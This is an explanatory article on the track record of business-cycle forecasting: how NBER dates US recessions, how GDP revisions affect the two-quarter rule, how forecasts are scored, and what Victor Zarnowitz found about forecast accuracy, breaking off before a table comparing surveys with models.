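# Business-Cycle Forecasting: Its Track Record and Whether Recessions Can Be Predicted

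## What is a recession, and when is it known to have begun?

Business-cycle forecasting tries to predict when an economy will grow, when it will shrink and by how much. Economists have published dated, checkable forecasts of this kind for about a century, and Victor Zarnowitz of the University of Chicago spent four decades comparing them with what then happened. The comparison matters most around recessions, because governments, firms and households all want advance warning of them. Judging whether a forecaster predicted a recession requires a date for when it began, and in the United States the accepted date is usually not known until at least six months afterwards.

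The business cycle alternates between expansions and recessions. During an expansion, economic activity rises until it reaches a peak. A recession follows and lasts until activity reaches a trough, where the next expansion starts. These terms refer to the direction of activity, not its level. The recession that began after December 2007 ended in June 2009, but the number of people on American payrolls did not pass its old high until May 2014, so for years many people would not have recognised the expansion as one. Expansion is the normal state. According to the chronology maintained by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, the average American recession between 1945 and 2020 lasted 10.3 months and the average expansion lasted 64.2 months.

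### How the committee picks its dates

The NBER published its first cycle dates in 1929. The US Department of Commerce began printing them in 1961 without endorsing them, and the government has never compiled its own. Since 1978, the NBER's Business Cycle Dating Committee has chosen the dates. The NBER's president appoints the committee's members, who are specialists in the field.

NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* defines a recession as a marked fall in activity that reaches well beyond one or two industries and goes on for longer than a few months. Depth, spread and duration must each be present to some degree, but an extreme reading on one can make up for a weak reading on another. In 2020, for example, activity fell for only two months, but NBER's dating committee still called it a recession because the fall was so deep and reached so much of the economy.

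The committee works mainly from six monthly series:

- real personal income less transfers (income after inflation, leaving out government benefits)
- payroll employment outside farming
- employment as measured by a survey of households
- real consumer spending
- manufacturing and trade sales, adjusted for prices
- industrial production

The committee has no formula for combining these measures, but NBER's *Business Cycle Dating* says that in recent decades the committee has put the most weight on income less transfers and payroll employment. The list excludes the unemployment rate because it can turn well before economic activity does. It rose from 4.4 percent in May 2007 to 5.0 percent in December 2007, while the economy was still growing, though slowly.

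Dating a cycle requires judgement because the series turn in different months. In *The business cycle dating process*, Robert Hall, who chaired the committee for its first 46 years, presents this as the basic problem. The four series that most influenced the choice of July 1990 as a peak did not all turn in the same month, though real income did peak that July.

The committee deliberately waits until it has no doubt that a recession has happened, and until the statistical agencies have made their standard revisions. As a result, it has not had to change a date since 1978. The table gives every peak since 1980, with the trough that ended each recession.

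| Peak | Committee's announcement | Delay in months | Trough |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1980 | 3 June 1980 | 5 | July 1980 |
| July 1981 | 6 January 1982 | 6 | November 1982 |
| July 1990 | 25 April 1991 | 9 | March 1991 |
| March 2001 | 26 November 2001 | 8 | November 2001 |
| December 2007 | 1 December 2008 | 12 | June 2009 |
| February 2020 | 8 June 2020 | 4 | April 2020 |

The average delay is a little over seven months. As the last column shows, the recessions of 1990–91 and 2020 were already over when the committee announced that they had begun, and the 2001 recession was in its final month. The committee takes longer to announce troughs, between eight and 21 months. *Recession Detection Using Real Time GDP Data* (Sikand and Zhang, 2026) presents a faster rule. Other faster rules exist too, but the committee's dates remain the standard against which researchers test both rules and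 forecasts.

### Two quarters of falling GDP

Newspapers often define a recession more simply, as two consecutive quarters of falling real gross domestic product (GDP), the inflation-adjusted value of what the economy produces. Many countries without a dating committee rely on this definition. The United States is unusual in considering indicators besides GDP, though the Japanese government does too, according to a commentary from the Belfer Center at Harvard.

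The rule works reasonably well as a quick definition of past recessions. Barro (2022) counted ten periods of two or more consecutive quarters of falling GDP between 1948 and the episode then under debate, and matched all ten to recessions on the NBER's list. The NBER lists twelve recessions over those years, so the rule missed two and raised no false alarms.

But the count uses revised figures, which nobody had at the time. On the early figures, the rule missed the recessions of 1980 and 2001. Zarnowitz and Moore (1986), in *Forecasting Recessions Under the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Law*, found that output, as the statistics then stood, had fallen in only one quarter of 1980, the second. They measured output by gross national product (GNP), a close relative of GDP and the headline measure at the time. According to a Project Syndicate column, the official statistics did not show two consecutive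 falls when the committee declared the 2001 recession, though revised statistics later showed three.

Later revisions broke up the run of declines again. As of December 2025, FRED's *Real Gross Domestic Product*, a table on the data website of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, showed real GDP falling 1.3 percent in the first quarter of 2001, rising 2.5 percent in the second and falling 1.6 percent in the third. (These and all the quarterly growth rates below are annual rates, meaning the growth that a full year at the quarter's pace would bring.) Revisions alone have therefore taken 2001 from failing the test to passing it and back to failing it. The recession of 1980 now passes the test.

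Data revisions have also erased a recession identified by the two-quarter rule. When Barro wrote in July 2022, the latest figures showed GDP falling in both of the first two quarters of that year. The committee announced no peak, and by December 2025 revisions had turned the second-quarter fall into a rise of 0.6 percent. In *Why Friends Don’t Let Friends Define Recessions as Two Consecutive Quarters* (Econbrowser, 2025), the economist Menzie Chinn uses this episode to explain why the committee waits. Chinn also notes that GDP fell for two quarters in 1947, just before Barro's count begins, but the NBER found no recession.

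The committee rejects the rule because two very small declines would satisfy it, and because GDP is quarterly while the committee wants to date recessions by month. The rule also ignores gross domestic income (GDI), which measures the same output by adding up what people and firms earned instead of what they produced. GDP and GDI are equal in principle but differ in practice, and the gap was important in both 2001 and 2007–09. The committee gives them equal weight.

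Congress wrote a looser rule into law in 1985. The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act required yearly cuts in the federal deficit, but provided for suspending them if reported growth stayed below one percent for two quarters in a row. When Zarnowitz and Moore tested this rule on past data, it identified the 1960 and 1980 recessions, which the stricter rule had missed, but it also flagged a mild slowdown about a year before the 1980 peak. The figures needed to trigger it came out eight months after the peak on average, and the typical recession since 1948 had lasted eleven months, so the cuts would have continued through most of the downturn.

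### What revision does to the figures

One difficulty is that GDP is an estimate, which the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) revises for years. The BEA publishes an "advance" estimate about a month after the quarter ends, then two more at monthly intervals as fuller source data come in. It then revises the figures annually and, roughly every five years, makes a comprehensive revision that may change the methods as well as the data.

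The start of the 2007–09 recession shows what this meant for people following the economy at the time. The first estimates appeared in BEA's *Gross Domestic Product, Fourth Quarter 2007 (advance)* (2008), *Gross Domestic Product, First Quarter 2008 (advance)* (2008), *Gross Domestic Product, Second Quarter 2008 (advance)* (2008) and *Gross Domestic Product, Third Quarter 2008 (advance)* (2008), and in *Real GDP Declines 3.8 Percent in Fourth Quarter* (2009). The middle column below comes from *U.S. Economic Statistics* (2009), a data sheet dated 8 January 2009, and the last column comes from the FRED table.

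| Quarter | First estimate (date) | As of January 2009 | As of December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007, fourth | +0.6 (30 January 2008) | −0.2 | +2.5 |
| 2008, first | +0.6 (30 April 2008) | +0.9 | −1.7 |
| 2008, second | +1.9 (31 July 2008) | +2.8 | +2.4 |
| 2008, third | −0.3 (30 October 2008) | −0.5 | −2.1 |
| 2008, fourth | −3.8 (30 January 2009) | not yet out | −8.5 |

The economy peaked in December 2007, but the first GDP estimates did not show a quarterly decline until 30 October 2008, ten months later, and that decline was slight. The first estimate for the first quarter of 2008 showed weak growth, where current figures show a clear decline. The fourth-quarter decline was more than twice as deep as first estimated. Within a month, BEA's *Real GDP Declines 6.2 Percent in Fourth Quarter* (2009) lowered that first estimate by 2.4 percentage points.

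Anyone relying on the two-quarter rule could not have declared a recession until 30 January 2009, when the data first showed a second consecutive quarterly fall in GDP. The committee was slow too, but it had announced the recession two months earlier because it also drew on employment and income data.

For 1983 to 2004, BEA put the average gap between its first and latest estimates of GDP growth at 1.2 percentage points, ignoring sign, which is large relative to the growth rates in the table. BEA also reported that its early estimates got the direction of GDP right 98 percent of the time. However, GDP fell in only four of the 88 quarters from 1983 through 2004 in the FRED table, so always guessing "up" would have been right 95 percent of the time.

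GDP estimates are still revised after they are published. The FRED table of December 2025 showed GDP falling by 0.6 percent in the first quarter of 2025, but a chart in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) shows that by November 2026 the estimate had become a rise of 0.1 percent. BEA raised its estimate of growth in the third quarter of 2026 from 3.4 percent in late October to 4.3 percent four weeks later (*GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026*, 2026).

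It is fair to compare a forecast with the best figures available today, but not to assume that the forecaster had them. Careful studies therefore reconstruct the real-time data, which are the figures as they stood on the day of the forecast.

### Forecasting, judging the present, and recognising

On 30 April 2008, new figures showed GDP growing at 0.6 percent for a second straight quarter. An economist that day could have asked three questions about the economy. The first was whether it would shrink over the coming year. Answering that is forecasting, which gets harder as the horizon, the time between the forecast and the period it is about, gets longer. The second was whether GDP was rising or falling in the current quarter. BEA would publish nothing on that until the end of July, so the economist had to estimate the answer from monthly data, which is called nowcasting. The third was whether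 a recession had already begun. One had begun four months earlier, but the growth figures gave no sign of it.

People often confuse the three, partly because the same economists do all of them with the same data. For nowcasting, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta has GDPNow, a model that links the components of GDP to monthly source data, according to the notes on FRED. On the day before a GDP release, economists can compare several such estimates, as Chinn did in Econbrowser's *On the Eve of the 2026Q3 Advance GDP Release* (2026). For recognition, James Hamilton, who also writes for the blog, publishes an index of how likely it is that the economy was in recession in a given quarter. He waits for another quarter of data before giving a value. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) put the latest reading at 3.5 percent.

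Judging forecasters' success requires separating the prediction of a recession from the recognition of one that has already begun. Zarnowitz and Moore found that surveys of forecasters signalled recessions about three months after the peak on average, while the output data took eight or nine months. After the peak of July 1981, forecasters in the quarterly survey they used first predicted two or more quarters of decline in November. Such signals are useful and much better than waiting for the statistics, but they are still recognition, even though every number in the survey is a forecast.

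### Where the forecasts come from

Six sources supply most of the evidence on how forecasters have done.

The Livingston Survey is the oldest of these surveys. Joseph Livingston, a Philadelphia newspaper columnist, began it in 1946, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia now runs it. Every June and December, the bank collects forecasts from economists in business, banking, government and universities.

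The quarterly Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF) began in 1968. The American Statistical Association and the NBER ran it until the Philadelphia Fed took over in 1990, so older papers call it the ASA-NBER survey. Panellists give point forecasts and the probability that real GDP will fall in the current quarter and in each of the next four. The Philadelphia Fed publishes the average probability for the quarter after the survey as the "Anxious Index". This index measures the chance of a fall in a single quarter, which can happen without a recession.

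Blue Chip Economic Indicators is a commercial newsletter that polls about 50 business economists every month and publishes their forecasts by name. The financial press calls the average of these forecasts the "Blue Chip consensus." Because the survey is monthly, it can reflect news sooner than the SPF.

Consensus Forecasts, from the London firm Consensus Economics, has done the same for many countries since 1989. Panels of economists, mostly at banks and research institutes, forecast growth for the current calendar year and the next. Studies that use these forecasts usually define a recession as a year in which real GDP fell, since most countries have no equivalent of the NBER's monthly dates.

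The International Monetary Fund publishes its *World Economic Outlook* each April and October, with shorter updates in between. It forecasts annual growth for nearly every country, including many that private forecasters barely follow.

Federal Reserve staff give the Fed's policymakers a forecast before each meeting on interest rates. Economists know it as the Greenbook, after the colour of its old cover, or since 2010 as the Tealbook. The Fed keeps each forecast confidential for about five years, so studies of its accuracy cannot cover the most recent forecasts.

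## How are economic forecasts scored?

Most of these forecasts are single numbers, such as 2 percent growth next year. Scoring one starts with its error, the gap between the forecast and the outcome. Analysts judge a long record by averaging the errors in three main ways.

The mean error keeps the plus and minus signs, so overestimates and underestimates cancel. It measures bias, a tendency to be too high or too low over the years. The mean absolute error ignores the signs and gives the average size of a miss. The root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error, also ignores the signs but gives large misses extra weight.

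In *CBO's Economic Forecasting Record* (2023), the Congressional Budget Office evaluates the economic forecasts it prepares for the US Congress. Its forecasts of average growth over two years, made between 1980 and 2021, had a mean error of about zero, a mean absolute error of 1.0 percentage point and a root mean square error (RMSE) of 1.3 points. The forecasts were neither too high nor too low on average, but they typically missed by about a point.

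The extra weight that RMSE gives to large misses matters for recessions. Suppose one forecaster is off by 1 point in each of four years, while another is exactly right for three years and then misses a recession by 4 points. Both have a mean absolute error of 1, but the first has an RMSE of 1 and the second has an RMSE of 2.

### The naive benchmark

An error means little without some idea of how hard the forecast was. Zarnowitz (1967), in *Summary Measures and Types of Error*, found that annual forecasts of GNP in dollars missed by $9 to $10 billion on average, ignoring sign. That was about 2 percent of GNP, which averaged $458 billion over 1953–63, but about half of the change the forecasters were trying to predict, since GNP rose by $19.8 billion in an average year.

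Comparing forecasters with one another does not solve the problem, because they tend to make similar errors. The Blue Chip consensus and the Congressional Budget Office both had an RMSE of 1.3 points, and the White House had one of 1.5. All three made their large errors in much the same years.

Researchers therefore compare the forecaster with a naive benchmark, a mechanical forecast that takes almost no effort to make. They divide the forecaster's RMSE by the benchmark's. A ratio below 1 means the forecaster was more accurate than the benchmark.

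Whether a forecast is judged accurate can depend on the forecasting rule it is compared with. In *Realistic Evaluation of Real-Time Forecasts in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, Stark (2010) compared the SPF's growth forecasts for 1985–2007 with those from several rules. One repeated the last quarter's growth. Another was an autoregression, which predicts growth from its own past values, and Stark re-estimated it each quarter using only the data available at the time.

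| Quarter forecast | SPF's RMSE | Ratio to "no change" | Ratio to autoregression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 1.40 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| One ahead | 1.65 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| Two ahead | 1.76 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Three ahead | 1.81 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| Four ahead | 1.78 | 0.74 | 0.98 |

The panel did well against the "no change" forecast even a year ahead, but that is a weak benchmark because growth varies so much from quarter to quarter. It had a clear advantage over the autoregression only in forecasting the current quarter, known as nowcasting. Its lead at longer horizons was too small to distinguish from luck. These years included only two recessions, both short, so the ratios mostly reflect performance in calm times.

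For other series, a forecast of "no change" is hard to beat. When Stark scored forecasts of the ten-year Treasury yield four quarters ahead, the panel's error was 1.02 times that of a no-change forecast. A fair test compares forecasts with the simple rule that works best for that series.

A forecast's score also depends on which version of the outcome data is used. The RMSE for the current quarter was 1.40 points when Stark used the first published growth figures, but 1.92 with the figures as they stood in 2010. The ratios changed less. The Philadelphia Fed's *Forecast Error Statistics for the Survey of Professional Forecasters* therefore offers five versions of the outcomes.

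### The Mincer–Zarnowitz regression

None of these averages reveals whether users could have improved the forecasts with a simple correction. Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, devised a test for that. It takes a set of past forecasts and outcomes and fits a straight line:

actual = a + b × forecast + error

If a = 0 and b = 1, the outcome equals the forecast plus an error that averages zero, so no adjustment of this kind would improve the forecast. When the forecaster predicts 3 percent growth, for example, growth averages 3 percent. Mincer and Zarnowitz call such forecasts unbiased and efficient. They test a = 0 and b = 1 jointly because a forecaster can be right on average but too high in some years and too low in others.

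A slope b below 1 means that the forecasts swing too widely. High forecasts turn out too high and low ones too low, so a user should pull them towards the average. A slope above 1 means that they are too timid. Take four years of growth, in percent:

| Year | Forecast | Actual | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Forecasts and outcomes both average 2, so the mean error is zero. But growth averaged 3 when the forecast was 4, and 1 when it was 0. Growth therefore differed by 2 points when forecasts differed by 4, so b = 0.5 and a = 1. The last column shows the corrected forecasts, 1 + 0.5 × forecast, which reduce the mean squared error from 2 to 1.

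Mincer and Zarnowitz split the mean squared error into three parts:

mean squared error = (mean error)² + (1 − b)² × variance of the forecasts + variance of the remaining error

In the example, 2 = 0 + 0.25 × 4 + 1. A correction can remove the bias and the faulty slope, but not the remaining error. For three sets of forecasts of the yearly change in GNP over 1953–63, the slopes were between 0.68 and 0.77, yet the remaining error made up 56 to 65 percent of the total. The slopes fell short of 1 partly because the forecasters lacked exact data on GNP when they started, and errors in the starting point tend to lower b.

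A forecast can pass the test and still have large errors. If outcomes equal an efficient forecast plus an error nobody could foresee, outcomes must vary more than forecasts. Forecasts are therefore not necessarily flawed just because they usually stay close to average growth. Researchers also test whether forecasters revise efficiently as news arrives.

### Yes-or-no forecasts

A forecaster can have a respectable average error and still miss recessions. Mincer and Zarnowitz also counted how often forecasters correctly predicted whether GNP would rise or fall. Across eight sets of annual forecasts, the forecasters were right 91 percent of the time overall, but they predicted all 64 increases and only seven of the 14 decreases.

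Scoring yes-or-no forecasts properly requires a two-by-two table. For example, *ROC and PRC Approaches to Evaluate Recession Forecasts* (Lahiri and Yang, 2023) uses the yield spread as its signal, measured as the ten-year Treasury yield minus the three-month yield on each trading day from January 1962 to November 2021. One version of its rule treats any day with a spread of 0.91 percentage points or less as a warning that a recession will begin within 12 months.

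| | A recession began within 12 months | None began |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 1,939 days | 3,425 days |
| No warning | 165 days | 10,289 days |

Three rates summarise the table:

- The hit rate, also called recall, is the share of days before a recession that carried a warning: 1,939 out of 2,104, or 92 percent.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of all other days that carried a warning: 3,425 out of 13,714, or 25 percent.
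- Precision is the share of warnings that came true: 1,939 out of 5,364, or 36 percent.

People easily misread the false-alarm rate as the share of warnings that were wrong. A forecaster can have a false-alarm rate of 25 percent even when 64 percent of the warnings were wrong.

The rule's accuracy, the share of days on which it was right, is 77 percent. Someone who never gave a warning would have been right on 87 percent of days, because a recession was less than a year away on only 13 percent of them. Never giving a warning would be even more accurate for a rarer event.

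One remedy is to subtract the false-alarm rate from the hit rate, as the philosopher Charles Peirce proposed in 1884. A forecaster who always predicts a recession, or never does, then scores zero. The yield-spread rule scores 0.67.

### Forecasts made as probabilities

Forecasts made as probabilities, like those in the SPF, show how sure the forecaster was, which a yes-or-no call leaves out. The usual measure of their accuracy is the Brier score. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) introduced it for weather forecasts. In its common modern form, the score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

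Suppose two people estimate the chance of recession in each of 20 quarters, two of which turn out to be in recession. The steady forecaster says 10 percent every time. The alert forecaster says 50 percent for both recession quarters and two others, and 5 percent for the remaining 16.

Steady: (2 × 0.9² + 18 × 0.1²) / 20 = 0.090

Alert: (4 × 0.5² + 16 × 0.05²) / 20 = 0.052

When an event is rare, almost anyone who gives it a low probability gets a low Brier score. The steady forecaster scored 0.090, close to the perfect score of zero, while knowing only how common recessions are and not when they would come. It is therefore again more useful to compare scores with a benchmark. With the steady forecaster as the benchmark, the alert forecaster's score is 42 percent lower.

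Squaring the gaps between forecasts and outcomes encourages forecasters to report the probabilities they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance of recession is 10 percent gets the best expected Brier score by saying 10 percent. Averaging the gaps without squaring them would give that forecaster a score of 0.18 for saying 10 percent every quarter and a better score, 0.10, for saying zero.

The log score has the same advantage. It averages the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so lower is again better. The steady forecaster gets 0.325 and the alert one 0.180. The two scores differ most in how they treat confident mistakes. If a recession occurs, a forecast of 1 percent instead of 10 percent raises the Brier penalty for that quarter by about a fifth, from 0.81 to 0.98, but doubles the log penalty. A forecast of zero in that case makes the log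 score infinite.

Calibration is a separate measure, which requires that events given a 10 percent chance happen about 10 percent of the time. The steady forecaster is perfectly calibrated, because two of the 20 quarters were in recession. The alert forecaster is nearly so, since two of the four quarters given a 50 percent chance were in recession and none of the 16 given 5 percent were. Calibration alone therefore doesn't show the alert forecaster's advantage, which is the ability to distinguish quarters with a high risk of recession from those with a low risk.

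The Brier score combines the two qualities. The steady forecaster scores 0.090. The alert forecaster's score is 0.040 lower for separating the quarters and 0.002 higher for imperfect calibration, which makes it 0.052. The 0.002 may be bad luck. If the true chance of recession were 5 percent in each of the 16 quarters, independently, there would be a 44 percent chance of no recession in any of them. Recessions are so rare that even decades of forecasts may not be enough to show whether a forecaster is well calibrated.

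### Scoring every threshold at once

A forecaster must choose a threshold to turn a yield spread or a probability into a recession warning. A looser threshold catches more recessions but also produces more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold.

The area under the curve summarizes it in one number. For the yield spread, this is the chance that a randomly chosen day in the year before a recession has a lower spread than a randomly chosen day from any other time. A signal no better than chance scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. Lahiri and Yang found an area of 0.913 for the spread, which looks excellent.

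The precision-recall curve instead plots precision against the hit rate, and the area under it was only 0.585. The two areas have different baselines. A worthless signal would score about 0.13 on this one, so the spread still did far better than chance. But 0.585 is a reason to trust its warnings much less than the first area would suggest.

The gap arises because recessions are rare. The false-alarm rate divides the false alarms by all the calm days, and there are so many of those that even thousands of false alarms make a modest percentage. Precision leaves out the calm days on which the rule correctly stayed silent. The rates are linked by a formula, in which r is the number of days before a recession divided by the number of other days:

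precision = (r × hit rate) / (r × hit rate + false-alarm rate)

In Lahiri and Yang's data, r is 0.153, so precision at the 0.91 threshold is 36 percent. If the two kinds of day were equally common, the same hit and false-alarm rates would give a precision of 79 percent. The alert forecaster has the same problem, with an ROC area of 0.94 even though half of the 50 percent warnings were false.

The area under the ROC curve does not depend on how common recessions are, which helps when comparing countries or periods. Precision measures how likely a warning is to come true, which is what someone who has just seen one wants to know.

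Both curves depend only on how a forecaster ranks the quarters, so they don't measure calibration. If the alert forecaster had divided every probability by ten, the ROC area would still be 0.94, but the Brier score would rise to 0.091, slightly worse than the steady forecaster's.

### When the two errors cost different amounts

Choosing a threshold means deciding how many false alarms to accept to avoid missing a recession. The econometrician Henri Theil, whom Mincer and Zarnowitz cite, held that a forecast is as good as the decision it leads to. Jordà (2013), in *Assessing the Historical Role of Credit*, applies this idea to warnings, arguing that the best threshold depends on the quality of the signal, how common the event is, and how much harm each kind of error does.

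Suppose that a central bank considers a missed warning ten times as costly as a false alarm, because a recession does lasting harm and it can reverse an unnecessary cut in interest rates. A trader who sells shares at every warning, and gives up gains whenever it proves false, might count the two errors equally. Applying these assumed costs to the daily counts from Lahiri and Yang, with one false-alarm day costing 1, gives these totals:

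| Warn when the spread is at or below | Hit rate | Precision | Cost to the trader | Cost to the central bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 63% | 1,660 | 11,164 |
| 0.50 points | 80% | 46% | 2,407 | 6,250 |
| 0.91 points | 92% | 36% | 3,590 | 5,075 |
| Never warn | 0% | none | 2,104 | 21,040 |

Of these options, the trader does best by waiting until the spread falls to zero, and the central bank does best with the loosest threshold. At the central bank's threshold, the trader would lose more than by ignoring the spread. Which of two signals is better can also depend on the user. Jordà shows that one may score better on a standard statistical measure while the other is better in the range of thresholds that a particular user cares about.

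If the forecast probability is calibrated, acting is worthwhile when the chance of recession exceeds the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a missed recession. That threshold is 1/11, or about 9 percent, for the central bank and 50 percent for the trader. A 30 percent forecast therefore justifies action by the central bank but not by the trader.

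## What did Zarnowitz find about the accuracy of forecasts?

Victor Zarnowitz spent most of his career applying measures like these to real forecasts. Born in Poland in 1919, he fled east when Germany invaded in 1939 and ended up in a Soviet labour camp. After the war he earned a doctorate at Heidelberg and emigrated to the United States, where he taught at the University of Chicago and did research for the NBER. Late in life he worked with the Conference Board, the business research group that publishes the US leading index. He died in 2009.

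Hardly anyone had checked forecasts methodically before Zarnowitz. Zarnowitz and Braun (1993), in *Twenty-two Years of the NBER-ASA Quarterly Economic Outlook Surveys*, trace the first attempt to the economist Cox, who in 1929 scored monthly forecasts from six sources for 1918–28. Cox found that the forecasts were moderately successful overall but poor in the recession of 1923–24. For decades afterwards, too few numerical forecasts were on record to do much more. The NBER began collecting forecasts systematically in 1963, and Zarnowitz published his first appraisal of them in 1967.

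### The first appraisal

Most of the forecasts came from business economists. A companion NBER study traced more than a third of the average error in their annual GNP forecasts to the preliminary figures they had to start from.

In his review *Forecasting Economic Conditions*, Zarnowitz (1972) found that business economists typically predicted GNP and industrial production better than mechanical extrapolations did one to three quarters ahead. At four quarters or more, their forecasts were generally no better than simply extending the recent trend.

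Forecasts for a whole calendar year did better, but predicting next year's growth in November is easier than it looks. Growth from one year's average to the next depends on growth in seven quarters. The weights are approximately 1/16, 2/16 and 3/16 for the last three quarters of the old year, then 4/16, 3/16, 2/16 and 1/16 for the quarters of the new one. So 6/16 of the weight falls on quarters that are over, or nearly over, when the forecast is made. Zarnowitz put the effective horizon of these forecasts at little more than six months.

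Timing also explains why annual forecasts seemed fairly good at turning points. Forecasters writing in late 1953 correctly expected GNP to be lower in 1954, but the economy had peaked around July 1953, and most observers could see the decline by the end of the year. The peaks of 1957 and 1960 also came well before the year-end forecasts. Zarnowitz concluded that forecasters had recognised these turns fairly promptly but had not predicted them. Forecasts made in the middle of one year for the next were a harder test, and they were not much better than guesswork at turning points. However, this evidence was thin, because only a tenth of the annual forecasts in the collection were made mid-year.

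### Annual forecasts from 1947 to 1976

Zarnowitz began to extend the NBER's collection in *On the Accuracy and Properties of Recent Macroeconomic Forecasts* (1978). He published a longer paper, *An Analysis of Annual and Multiperiod Quarterly Aggregate Forecasts*, in 1979 and reprinted it in a 1992 book.

The record starts badly. Economists expected a slump after the Second World War, as there had been after the First. One reputable group of private forecasters predicted that GNP in dollars would fall by 6 percent in 1947, and it rose by about 11 percent. The group forecast a slight fall for 1948, and GNP rose by about as much again. A larger panel did predict the fall of nearly 2 percent in 1949, but then expected a further drop of 3.5 percent in 1950, when GNP grew by more than 10 percent. (The Korean War, which nobody had in their forecasts, accounts for part of that.)

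Forecasts for 1953 to 1976 look much better. A group of private forecasts missed dollar GNP growth by an average of 1.2 percentage points, while repeating the previous year's growth rate would have missed by 3.1 points. The forecasts also tracked the ups and downs of growth from year to year, which the extrapolations hardly did.

Some of that success came from errors that cancelled out. Growth in dollar GNP is roughly real growth plus inflation, and forecasters who were too optimistic about real growth tended to underestimate inflation in the same year. They made both errors in 1973–74, so their dollar GNP forecasts hid how badly they had misjudged real growth.

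Zarnowitz sorted the errors in real GNP forecasts into three types. One was the turning-point error, in which the forecaster got the direction wrong, usually by predicting growth in a year when output fell.

| Type of error | Number | Average size, in points | Share of total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth underestimated | 33 | 1.12 | 47% |
| Growth overestimated | 21 | 0.92 | 24% |
| Turning-point error | 8 | 2.85 | 29% |

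About one in eight errors were turning-point errors, but they made up more than a quarter of the total size of the errors. Zarnowitz had ten forecasts for 1954, 1958, 1970 and 1974, all years when real GNP fell, and eight of them predicted growth.

Paul Samuelson had argued that turning-point errors matter little because they are rare, and that forecasters must accept them to keep errors small the rest of the time. Zarnowitz rejected both claims. The table provides the evidence against the first. Against the second, he pointed out that nobody had ever demonstrated such a trade-off, and he called it "a counsel of despair" for forecasters to accept one. But with only eight errors from a handful of years, he could not demonstrate that there was no trade-off.

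### Has forecasting got better or worse?

By the 1980s critics were complaining that economists' forecasts had deteriorated. Zarnowitz answered them in a 1986 paper, *The Record and Improvability of Economic Forecasting*, also reprinted in the 1992 book. He assembled the longest series of annual forecasts he could authenticate, including those from surveys, the White House and two econometric models. As a benchmark for the forecasts of real growth, he used average growth over the previous four years.

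| Years | Forecasters' average error, in points | Benchmark's average error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959–67 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| 1962–76 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| 1969–76 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 0.3 |
| 1977–84 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 0.3 |

The forecasters' errors had barely changed. The ratio improved because growth became more erratic, which made the benchmark much less accurate. Zarnowitz read this as a sign that forecasting may have improved, since the forecasters had kept their errors down even though growth was harder to predict.

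The forecasters' error of 1.0 point, against 3.2 for the benchmark, makes them look better than they were. They had three quarters of data for the year just ending, while the benchmark used only annual averages. Stark's autoregression later showed that a benchmark using recent quarters is much harder to beat. That result supports what Zarnowitz had found in the 1960s about long horizons, and weakens the favorable impression of forecasters left by his annual tables.

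The rest of the 1986 paper deals with when the errors happened. Zarnowitz took the median of one-year-ahead forecasts from five prominent sources for each quarter from 1971 to early 1985, then split the 56 quarters by phase of the business cycle.

| | Expansions (44 quarters) | Contractions (12 quarters) |
|---|---|---|
| Real growth: average error, ignoring sign | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| Real growth: average error, keeping sign | −0.4 | +2.9 |
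| Inflation: average error, ignoring sign | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Unemployment rate: average error, ignoring sign | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Unemployment rate: average error, keeping sign | +0.1 | −1.0 |

In expansions, forecasters slightly underpredicted growth. In contractions, they overpredicted it by 2.9 points on average. The average miss in contractions, in either direction, was 3.0 points, so nearly all of the error must have been overprediction. They also underestimated unemployment by one point. Contractions made up about a fifth of the period but accounted for about 40 percent of the total error in forecasting growth.

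The twelve quarters are limited evidence because they come from only three recessions, with ten from the long ones of 1973–75 and 1981–82. One-year-ahead forecasts for neighbouring quarters also share most of their errors. Still, the gap is wide, and it fits what Zarnowitz had found in data from the 1950s and 1960s. He attributed it partly to strains that build up late in an expansion and leave the economy vulnerable to shocks it would otherwise absorb.

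The split also undercut the claim that forecasts had become less accurate. When Zarnowitz divided the same 56 quarters into four equal periods, the average error for growth was largest in the last one, at 2.4 points, but that period contained the 1981–82 recession. Forecast accuracy in a period depends more on how many recession quarters it contains than on when it falls.

Official and private forecasters have had the same bad years since 1980, which is consistent with this. Anyone who judges forecasters on a period without a recession will therefore rate them too highly.

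### Surveys against models

Forecasters disagreed about method as well. The large econometric models of the 1960s and 1970s were meant to replace informal judgement with hundreds of equations describing how spending, prices and interest rates affect one another. Firms such as Chase Econometrics, Data Resources (DRI) and Wharton sold forecasts from these models to businesses. Their operators still had to supply assumptions about matters outside the model, and they routinely adjusted by hand any results that looked wrong.

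In 1976 Robert Lucas attacked the theory behind these models, and in 1980 Christopher Sims proposed an alternative, the vector autoregression (VAR). A VAR contains only a few variables and predicts each from the past values of all of them. Economists use economic theory only to choose the variables, and they don't adjust the output.

The weakness of a VAR is that it has many coefficients to estimate. The one in Zarnowitz's comparison used six past quarters of five variables, so each equation had 30 coefficients on past values. Its builders first estimated them from about 70 quarters of data. With so many coefficients and so little data, a model easily fits chance patterns that will not recur. Robert Litterman therefore developed a Bayesian version, the BVAR, which starts from prior beliefs about the coefficients and adjusts them only as far as the data warrant.

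Zarnowitz compared the contenders using other economists' tabulations. These are root mean squared errors for real GNP growth, averaged over horizons of one to six quarters, with growth at annual rates:

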